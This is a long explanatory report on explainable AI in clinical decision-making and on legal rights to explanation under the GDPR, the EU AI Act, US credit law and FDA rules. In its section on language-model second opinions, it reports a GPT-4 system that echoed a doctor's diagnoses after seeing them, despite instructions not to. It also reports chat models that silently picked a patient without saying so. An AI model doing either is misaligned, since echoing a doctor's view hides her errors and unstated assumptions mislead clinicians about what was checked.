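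When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that lets staff vote on an interface could therefore choose the one that helps them catch the fewest errors. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got the whole replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2 to 11 percent with these designs. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

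Experts may react differently from people paid a little to judge photographs of meals. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. But in Xu and colleagues' skin disease experiment, seeing the AI's answer first made physicians who read written reasons defer to it more. Waiting 30 seconds for the AI's answer on each of 60 scans a day would also take up half an hour of a radiologist's time, unless they used the wait to read the scan.

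### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the reasons for and against it. Most explainable AI works like Bluster. Miller wants software that works like Prudence, and he calls this approach evaluative AI.

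His prototype for skin lesions covers seven diagnoses. It highlights the three that are reasonably likely, without ranking them, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

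Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists that supports this approach. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

Le and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. For each sign, the software compares how common it is with a given disease and with the alternatives:

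weight of evidence = log [ P(sign | disease) ÷ P(sign | any alternative) ]

A positive weight is evidence for the disease, and a negative weight is evidence against it. Suppose a swollen leg occurs in 40 percent of breathless patients with a lung clot and in 10 percent of other breathless patients (the figures are invented). The ratio is 4, and the weight is its natural logarithm, about +1.4. If fever occurs in 15 percent of the patients with a clot and 45 percent of the others, the ratio is one third and the weight is about −1.1. For a patient with both signs, the weights add up to about +0.3, which multiplies the odds of a clot by 4 × ⅓ = 1.33. A probability of 20 percent would rise to 25 percent. Adding the weights is correct only if the two signs occur independently, both among patients with a clot and among those without.

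The doctor who accepted the diagnosis of pneumonia in the earlier example would have found the swollen leg listed as evidence for a clot if she had looked.

In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked lay people to judge from six facts whether a house was cheap, medium-priced or expensive. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price classes. The third group made the most accurate decisions. They chose the model's answer less often when it was wrong than the group that had seen the answer, but also slightly less often when it was right.

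People in the third group relied more on the evidence shown and less on what they already knew. That could be a drawback in medicine, where a doctor's own knowledge often exposes mistakes. The weights also come from a model, which can get them wrong. The design also doesn't fully hide the model's answer, because if the diseases are equally common to begin with, that answer is the disease with the highest total.

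*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the same method to images of skin cancer, but testing lay people on houses is still very different from testing doctors in a clinic. Miller admits that doctors may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort. He recommends the approach for infrequent, serious decisions where there is time to explore. When he described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. However, the audience was not under the time pressure of a busy clinic, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

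### Comparing labelled images

A radiologist can also check an AI's diagnosis by comparing the X-ray with confirmed examples. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that puts four X-rays next to the AI's diagnosis. Physicians have confirmed that all four show that condition, and the radiologist judges whether the new X-ray looks like them. The images don't show how the AI reached its diagnosis, so the study tests checking without any explanation of the model.

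Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each kind of display. The AI was correct on two thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Physicians right when the AI was right | Physicians right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with four labelled images | 69% | 27% |

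The labelled images didn't help physicians catch wrong diagnoses, though they may have helped them accept correct ones. That five-point gain is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval around the 69 percent runs from 57 to 81. Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 70 percent with this display, but that figure covers only the cases where the AI was right. A weighted average that includes the cases where it was wrong is about 55 percent, compared with 52 percent for the bare diagnosis.

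The X-rays the AI got wrong were hard ones, which physicians seldom diagnosed correctly even without AI, so bad advice could turn few right answers into wrong ones. The maze with three exits suggests another reason. Four pictures of fluid around the lung show what fluid looks like, but a radiologist who is unsure whether she is seeing fluid or a collapsed lung needs pictures of both. A version that retrieved images for the two or three most likely diagnoses would be worth testing.

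### Comparing reasoning with a language model

Everett and colleagues customised GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before answering, while the other wrote their own answers first and pasted them into the system. The system could then produce a table showing which diagnoses came from the doctor, the AI or both, with a short critique of each.

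Doctors scored 85 percent when the AI answered first and 82 percent when it answered second, compared with 75 percent when they used ordinary resources such as search engines. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. The 19-point scoring scheme also rewards good reasoning, so these percentages aren't rates of correct diagnosis.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement in their trial to its design. This is plausible but unproven, because no group in their trial got the same advice without the comparison. Only 8 percent of their doctors were new to generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial. The 75 percent figure also comes from answers that doctors in the second group gave before seeing the AI's, so part of that group's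 gain may come from looking at the case twice.

Among doctors in the trial who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted it and rose in 52. The trial didn't include planted errors to test who would catch them.

It also showed that an AI asked for a second opinion can repeat the doctor's diagnoses if it sees them first. The AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's view, but in a sample of cases where it had seen her answers, its own list contained all three of her diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When it had not seen them, the figure was 3 percent. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is unlikely to catch her mistakes, and its agreement will make her more confident in them. A simple remedy would be to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's, and to hide that analysis until she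 has answered.

### Asking follow-up questions

A chat assistant lets a clinician ask for the specific evidence she needs. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard of charts and sliders. Both used the same methods, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, to explain the same heart disease model.

The study recruited ten people with health care backgrounds but had to exclude five, partly because their questionnaires showed signs of being written by an AI. Four of the remaining five used the chat to correctly name the factor that had most influenced one patient's prediction. With the dashboard, all five named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the two charts were side by side. Participants found the chat easier and clearer but trusted it no more than the dashboard. One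 thought the language model running the chat was also making the predictions.

These results are only hints because the study had five participants, and nobody tested whether either interface helped them reject a wrong prediction. The system's design is more instructive because it prevents the language model from misreporting a SHAP value, as the narrative-writing models described earlier could. The model only chooses which calculation to run and never receives the result, which a separate program puts into a fixed template. It can still choose the wrong calculation, and the best of six language models chose correctly in about 90 percent of 343 test requests. When a request didn't specify a patient, some models picked patient 0 or 1 without saying so, so a doctor could read an accurate explanation of the wrong patient's result.

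### Uncertainty, known limits and layers

A confidence figure is quick to read, and Fok and Weld cite experiments in which highlighting influential words helped people no more than showing the AI's confidence. But confidence figures aren't a reliable safeguard either. Buçinca and colleagues told some participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and those participants did no better than others who saw an ordinary explanation. A warning shown only when the AI is unsure also can't help people catch its confident mistakes. Confidence figures are useful only if they match the AI's accuracy. For example, the AI should be right in about 90 of every 100 cases it marks as 90 percent, and a hospital has to check this on its own patients.

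A doctor who knows an AI system's limits can tell when to be careful before she sees its answer. Fok and Weld compare this with a camera's automatic exposure, which experienced photographers override in snow because they know it gets snow wrong. If a fracture detector rarely raises false alarms but often misses hairline cracks, a doctor can accept "fracture" fairly readily and look again whenever it reports nothing. To do this, she needs only one sentence about the software and no explanation of its answer for the individual scan.

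Designers often try to include all the detail by showing a short explanation first and more on request. Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026), in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, recommend this layered approach after surveying 60 people about software that summarises patients' reviews of doctors. Forty-five percent wanted text combined with visuals and 27 percent wanted text alone. But the survey recorded preferences about a system the respondents hadn't used, and 95 percent of them had a university degree.

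People's preferences may have little to do with what helps them. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians diagnosed lung diseases with explanations they could click to open, shown as a decision tree, flowchart, table or highlighted text. The physicians trusted and liked highlighted text the most, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They were right more than 95 percent of the time, so a better format could have improved their accuracy only slightly.

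The main risk with layered explanations is that nobody opens the second layer, especially if clinicians mostly look for the AI's reasons when they disagree with it, as the interviews suggested. The top layer should therefore include whatever is most likely to expose a mistake, such as the date of the blood test the software used or the strongest finding against its diagnosis.

### Testing a design before use

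Suppose a hospital's software tells pharmacists when to lower a drug dose because a patient's kidneys are weak. A new design also shows the kidney result and current dose the software used, with their dates, and the best reason against its advice. The hospital could test the new design as follows.

1. Name the decision. The pharmacist has to decide whether to change tonight's dose. "Understanding the software" is not a decision, and nobody could mark it right or wrong.
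2. Include cases where the software is wrong, and wrong in different ways. It might use an old kidney result, misread the current dose, or draw a bad conclusion from correct data. Showing the date would help mainly with the old result.
3. Compare the design with the same advice unexplained, not just with no software.
4. Test the people who will use it. These are the pharmacists who cover the wards at night, with their usual interruptions, and not volunteers from the computing department.
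5. Measure how many errors people catch, how much good advice they reject and how long they take. Satisfaction can help explain why people avoid a design, but the hospital shouldn't choose by it.

Say that 40 pharmacists take part, half with each version, and each sees 12 cases with wrong advice and 18 with right advice. These are invented results:

| | Plain advice | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 96 of 240 (40%) | 144 of 240 (60%) |
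| Right advice accepted | 342 of 360 (95%) | 324 of 360 (90%) |
| Right decisions overall | 438 of 600 (73%) | 468 of 600 (78%) |

The new design helped pharmacists catch more errors in the test, but it could lead to fewer right decisions on the wards. The test included many wrong answers in order to measure how often people catch them, while the software might be wrong only 5 percent of the time in practice. For every 1,000 patients, that would mean 50 pieces of wrong advice and 950 of right advice. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the test, the new design would lead them to catch ten more errors but reject about 48 more pieces of good advice. It would increase the number of right decisions only if the software were wrong more than 20 percent of the time.

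The hospital might still want this design if missing an error is at least five times as harmful as rejecting a good suggestion. If not, it should ask why pharmacists turned down good advice in 36 cases. Perhaps they rejected the advice even when the reason given against it was trivial. The designers could then show that reason only when it is strong and test again with new cases, because the pharmacists will remember the old ones.

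## What explanation does the law give a person affected by an automated decision?

A hospital can test different explanations and choose which ones its staff see, but someone who loses a loan, a job or a benefit to an automated decision has no such choice and often learns only what the law requires others to tell her.

### Why have such a right?

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the case for a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to look after their own interests in an institution that has power over them. To do this, they need to have a say in the rules, adjust what they do to meet them, and get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. A borrower who doesn't know why she was refused a loan can't tell the bank that it has mixed her up with her sister, argue that its rule is unfair, or pay off the right debt before she applies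 again.

Vredenburgh thinks this matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for rating schoolteachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex, and its maker kept the details secret. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had seen colleagues lose their jobs, asked how the city could justify a measure it couldn't explain.

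Evidence that something has gone wrong isn't always enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. They wouldn't know what the test was supposed to measure, or whether it did so well.

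Tailoring an explanation to each person would be expensive, but a simple one may leave out what matters. Vredenburgh would require only the general rule and the reasons for it, with free experts to help people use them. Her example is an Australian programme that accused people of owing welfare money after spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The programme would count her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had rightly claimed benefits. She would see the mistake if she were told, in one sentence, that the programme averages yearly income.

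Other philosophers doubt that this supports a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch a bad decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to justify one. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) argue that people can defend themselves with an explanation only if it is true and can be checked. They say that requiring such explanations makes decisions less accurate when nobody can set the criteria in advance. Self-advocacy therefore can't justify a general right by itself, though legality, fairness or trust may justify explanations in particular settings.

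The objection about accuracy is stronger for hiring than for credit, where lenders can usually state their criteria beforehand. Karlan and Kugelberg's objection is harder to assess, because people who never learn the reason for a decision rarely find out that it was wrong.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

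Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for information about such decisions, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Neither article uses the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the law's introduction, which helps judges interpret the articles but isn't binding.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. A credit agency can say before anyone applies which kinds of data it uses and what the score is for, but it can say which facts affected one applicant's score, and by how much, only after it has scored that applicant. They read Article 15 as requiring only the general explanation.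 They also noted that an earlier draft of the law had included a right to have specific decisions explained, which legislators seemed to have removed on purpose.

Selbst and Powles, in *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation*, replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision is a right to explanation. In their view, the information must at least enable people to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

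Even on this reading, the word "solely" excludes most medical decisions, because a doctor normally makes them. But in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

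A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her any more.

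In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. When CK tried to have the court's decision enforced, the city of Vienna ruled that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. The score the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, which didn't fit a refusal apparently based on an assessment that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month.

CK went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose. The expert wanted CK to have:

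- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much. The judges answered that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and its result. The organisation must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Their main reason, which was close to Selbst and Powles' argument, was that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand why it was made.

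The judges didn't adopt the expert's list. According to paragraph 59, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. Paragraph 62 suggests that the Vienna court could accept telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which two of the three 2017 sceptics had proposed with another colleague that same year.

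A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

The Vienna court had also worried that a company could give a false explanation and nobody would notice. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, but CK can't detect one by reading it. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* argues that post hoc explanations are too unreliable for identifying unfair decisions, so a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models. This unreliability is a serious problem for explanations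 that approximate a model, but less so for the kind in paragraph 62, where a company can change one fact, run the real model again and report the exact result. The company can still choose which changes to report, so an authority may need to test some changes itself.

### A letter that fails and one that passes

Suppose a lender uses an invented credit score and accepts applicants with 600 points or more.

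| Fact | Points available | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 400 | 400 |
| Monthly income | Under €1,500: 0; €1,500 to €2,499: 60; €2,500 or more: 100 | €1,900: 60 |
| Time at current address | Under one year: 0; one to three years: 30; longer: 50 | Eight months: 0 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 120; one: 50; more: 0 | One: 50 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under half: 80; half or more: 20 | 70 percent: 20 |
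| Total | | 530 |

The software refuses her application without anyone looking at it, and she asks why. This answer would fail:

> We assessed your application with a statistical model that takes account of your finances, address history and payment behaviour, and gives each an appropriate weight. Unfortunately, your score did not meet our requirements.

The letter would be just as true of any other refused applicant, so she can't tell which facts the lender used or correct any that are wrong. The judges objected to formulas because people can't follow them, so sending the calculation instead would also fail if the score came from 500 decision trees. The table might be acceptable here because the score is short enough for her to follow.

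This answer would probably pass:

> Our software refused your application because you scored 530 points and we require 600. It used four facts about you: your income of €1,900 a month, your eight months at your current address, one missed payment in the past two years (a phone bill from May), and your use of 70 percent of your credit limit. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 600 and we would have accepted you. An income of €2,500 alone would have raised your score only to 570, and using less than half of your credit limit alone would have raised it only to 590. A full year at your address together with using less than half of your limit would have raised it to 620. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can write to us. A member of staff will read what you say and review the decision.

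If she paid that phone bill on time, she now knows what to dispute. If she missed it, the last figure is more useful, because in four months she'll have been at her address for a year and she may be able to pay down her card. A lender that reported only the missed payment would have told her the truth but not the easiest way to qualify.

The letter doesn't say why one missed phone bill should lower the score by 70 points. Vredenburgh would want the letter to include the reason, because people can't challenge a rule without knowing the reasons for it. The Court of Justice requires the lender to explain the principles it applied, but doesn't clearly require the lender to justify them.

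### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, adds a second right. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation based a decision about her on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

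The organisation that used the system has to give the explanation, not the company that built it. *EU AI Act Article 86*, on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that the right to an explanation applies even when a human was involved in the decision. A loan officer who refuses an application after reading an AI-generated score would therefore have to explain how much the score counted and what else affected the decision.

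But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply. The list includes AI for scoring people's credit, selecting job applicants, deciding on public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. It also includes AI for the triage of emergency patients, but not most diagnostic software. That software generally counts as high-risk through Annex I, which lists the EU's product safety laws, including the one on medical devices.

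| Decision | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a loan with nobody involved | Yes | Only for anything the GDPR doesn't already give |
| A loan officer refuses after considering an AI score | Only if the officer draws strongly on the score | Yes |
| A nurse uses AI to rank emergency patients by urgency | Usually not | Yes, if the ranking seriously affects the patient |
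| A radiologist diagnoses cancer with help from AI | Usually not | No |

The patient in the last row can still ask her doctor, and the ordinary rules on consent still apply, but neither of these two rights requires the hospital to explain what the AI contributed. The Act's duties to clinicians who use such devices are separate.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The AI Act's duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July.

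| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain in the high-risk group. The Omnibus neither postpones nor amends Article 86. It postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

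The right already exists in law, but it may be of little use until the end of 2027. The rule that makes a system in Annex III "high-risk" is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no such system is high-risk yet. The postponed part also contains the supplier's duty to give its customers the information they need for an explanation, so a bank might have to explain a decision to an applicant before its supplier has to provide that information.

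The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111, the rule on older systems. If a high-risk system predates the new start date, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this could exempt a bank that is still using its current scoring software in 2030. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly. Courts may interpret these provisions more in applicants' favour, but until they do, an applicant refused by software alone has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

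### Article 22 in Brussels and London

A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR, and the European Commission's original version would have changed Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that the governments' compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 stays as it is until the Council and the Parliament agree on a text.

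Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles that allow solely automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, even if a clerk clicked "confirm". For significant decisions of this kind, organisations must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to step in. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

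### Reasons from American lenders

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 15(1)(h), but it has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. A lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

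The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The regulation expressly states that it isn't enough to tell the applicant that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the required score. The first letter to the invented applicant would therefore fail in America too. But an American lender could satisfy Regulation B with much less detail than the second letter gives, for example with "missed payment" and "high use of available credit". The official commentary says that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. From those two reasons, she would know what to dispute, but not that the missed payment alone had decided the outcome.

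In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even if its algorithm is too complicated to explain. In a second circular in 2023, it added that ticking the nearest item on the bureau's sample form isn't enough if the real reason was something else. The bureau has withdrawn much of its guidance since 2025, so these circulars are weak support, but the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation.

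Some states have gone beyond credit. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. From 1 January 2027, people can ask such a business about the logic of the technology and how it was used in their case. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data already covered by federal financial and medical privacy laws, so many banks and hospitals will have to explain less than the list of subjects suggests. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that included a duty to give people the principal reasons for an adverse AI-assisted decision, but its legislature postponed the law in 2025.

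### A secret score in a sentencing hearing

Eric Loomis had no such right when a Wisconsin judge sentenced him in 2013. Prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the judge included bar charts from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

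Loomis argued that using COMPAS scores in his sentencing was unfair, because the company that made COMPAS kept the calculation secret and he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the result. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that the scores came from his own answers and from public records, so he could check whether those facts were right. It also found that the judge would have passed the same sentence without the scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

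The Wisconsin court ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that contain the scores to carry written warnings, including one that the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors.

Checking the facts would have helped Loomis if the program had recorded an arrest that never happened. But checking them couldn't show him whether his age or his past arrests had put him in the high-risk group, or whether a slightly different answer would have moved him out of it. The applicant in the invented credit case would be in the same position if the lender confirmed her four facts but refused to tell her anything about the points.

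## What must a medical AI tool explain to the clinician who uses it?

The rules for medical products mostly determine what risk-score software must show the doctor who uses it. She can't demand reasons under the laws that protect a refused borrower or a defendant like Eric Loomis, because the software hasn't decided anything about her.

In the United States, the first question is whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and reviews many of them before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, partly on condition that professionals can check the basis of its advice.

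### Four criteria for the exemption

The software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
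4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January with a slightly corrected version. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can use it to see which products the FDA intends to regulate.

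The first criterion depends on the form of the data. Software can use a radiologist's written report of a suspicious lump, but if it analyses the mammogram itself, it is a device. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum, and treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not vital signs that staff take at separate appointments. Nearly all the software in the imaging experiments described earlier would fail this criterion.

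Under the third criterion, software can give a professional a list of options, ranked or unranked. It fails the criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, or if it advises patients or their carers. An app for checking moles at home would fail on two counts, because it analyses a photograph and gives the result to a patient.

Only the fourth criterion concerns explanation. It depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, so the developer doesn't have to prove that doctors review the advice. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review it.

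### What the clinician should be able to see

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the information in the left-hand column. The right-hand column gives examples of this information for an invented tool that suggests diabetes drugs.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | For family doctors treating adults with type 2 diabetes, not for emergencies |
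| Inputs, with their relevance, how to obtain them and the quality needed | Latest long-term blood sugar result, kidney test from the past three months, weight, current drugs |
| General method, in plain language | Finds the drugs the national guideline allows, then ranks them with a statistical model |
| Data behind the method | 40,000 patients at 12 clinics, few of them over 80 |
| Results of validation studies | Tested on 5,000 patients at other clinics; less accurate for people with kidney disease |
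| Known and unknown facts about this patient | "The kidney result is 14 months old, and there is no weight on record" |

The first five rows would be the same for every patient, and only the last describes the doctor's current case. That row is also the most likely to reveal a mistake tonight. The FDA adds that it helps to show how the logic applied to the patient, for example by matching her results to the criteria in a guideline.

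Developers can choose another approach if it also allows independent review. The FDA wants them to provide adequate background information even when their software is proprietary or complex. It also wants them to put the most useful information first and make further detail available, so that they don't overload the reader.

One of the FDA's examples describes software that explains too little to the doctors who use it. The software reads a woman's medical record, including the written report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and tells doctors what it is for and how well it performed. The FDA would still treat it as a medical device because doctors don't learn exactly which information it uses, can't judge whether the results would hold for their own patients, and have no information about the key variables that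 influenced the recommendation.

The last reason comes close to requiring a feature attribution. But a bar chart of the key variables wouldn't make up for the other two omissions, and the FDA's recommendations don't include a test of whether such a chart matches the model's calculation.

In another example, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. Doctors need to review the published research behind the ranking, but the software fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't give them the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

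### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because it is concerned about automation bias. This bias can lead a doctor to make an error of commission, such as giving the wrong antibiotic because the software recommended it, or an error of omission, such as overlooking sepsis because no alarm sounded.

The argument is that a clinician in an emergency doesn't have time to weigh other information, so automation bias increases. She therefore can't independently review the recommendation, and the software fails the fourth criterion. Even a very clear explanation wouldn't change this, because she has no time to use it.

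In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, lawyers at Cooley object that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. They also point out that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 paper, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics before smartphones were common.

That citation offers little support, but the conclusion about urgent decisions doesn't depend much on psychological evidence, because a nurse with half a minute can't read a validation study. The assumption that professionals with enough time and information will rely on their own judgement is more doubtful. The medical students in Wuhan had time and written reasons and still moved towards wrong advice.

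### Three invented tools

Consider three products:

- The diabetes tool gives family doctors a ranked list of drugs, with everything in the table above.
- A sepsis alarm uses blood test results and vital signs that nurses record twice a day, and pages a doctor when it detects probable sepsis.
- A chatbot for doctors, built on an LLM, receives typed symptoms and test results and lists possible diagnoses with reasons.

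| Criterion | Diabetes tool | Sepsis alarm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets it | Probably meets it | Meets it if it accepts only medical information in text |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Meets it | Probably meets it |
| 3. Recommendations to professionals | Meets it | Fails, because the alarm is a specific diagnostic output | Meets it if it lists options |
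| 4. Independent review | Meets it | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Unclear |
| Device? | No | Yes | Unclear |

Small changes to a tool's design or intended users can alter whether it counts as a device. The diabetes tool would become a device if it analysed readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The chatbot would become one if it interpreted photographs of rashes or if the company offered it to patients. But the sepsis alarm would remain a device even if its developer added a perfect list of reasons.

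The fourth criterion is the hard one for the chatbot to meet. Its developer can write "not for emergencies" on the label, but a doctor can still type in a case of sudden chest pain. The developer should also describe the data behind the chatbot well enough for the doctor to judge whether they represent her patients. That is hard when another company trained the model on an enormous amount of general text.

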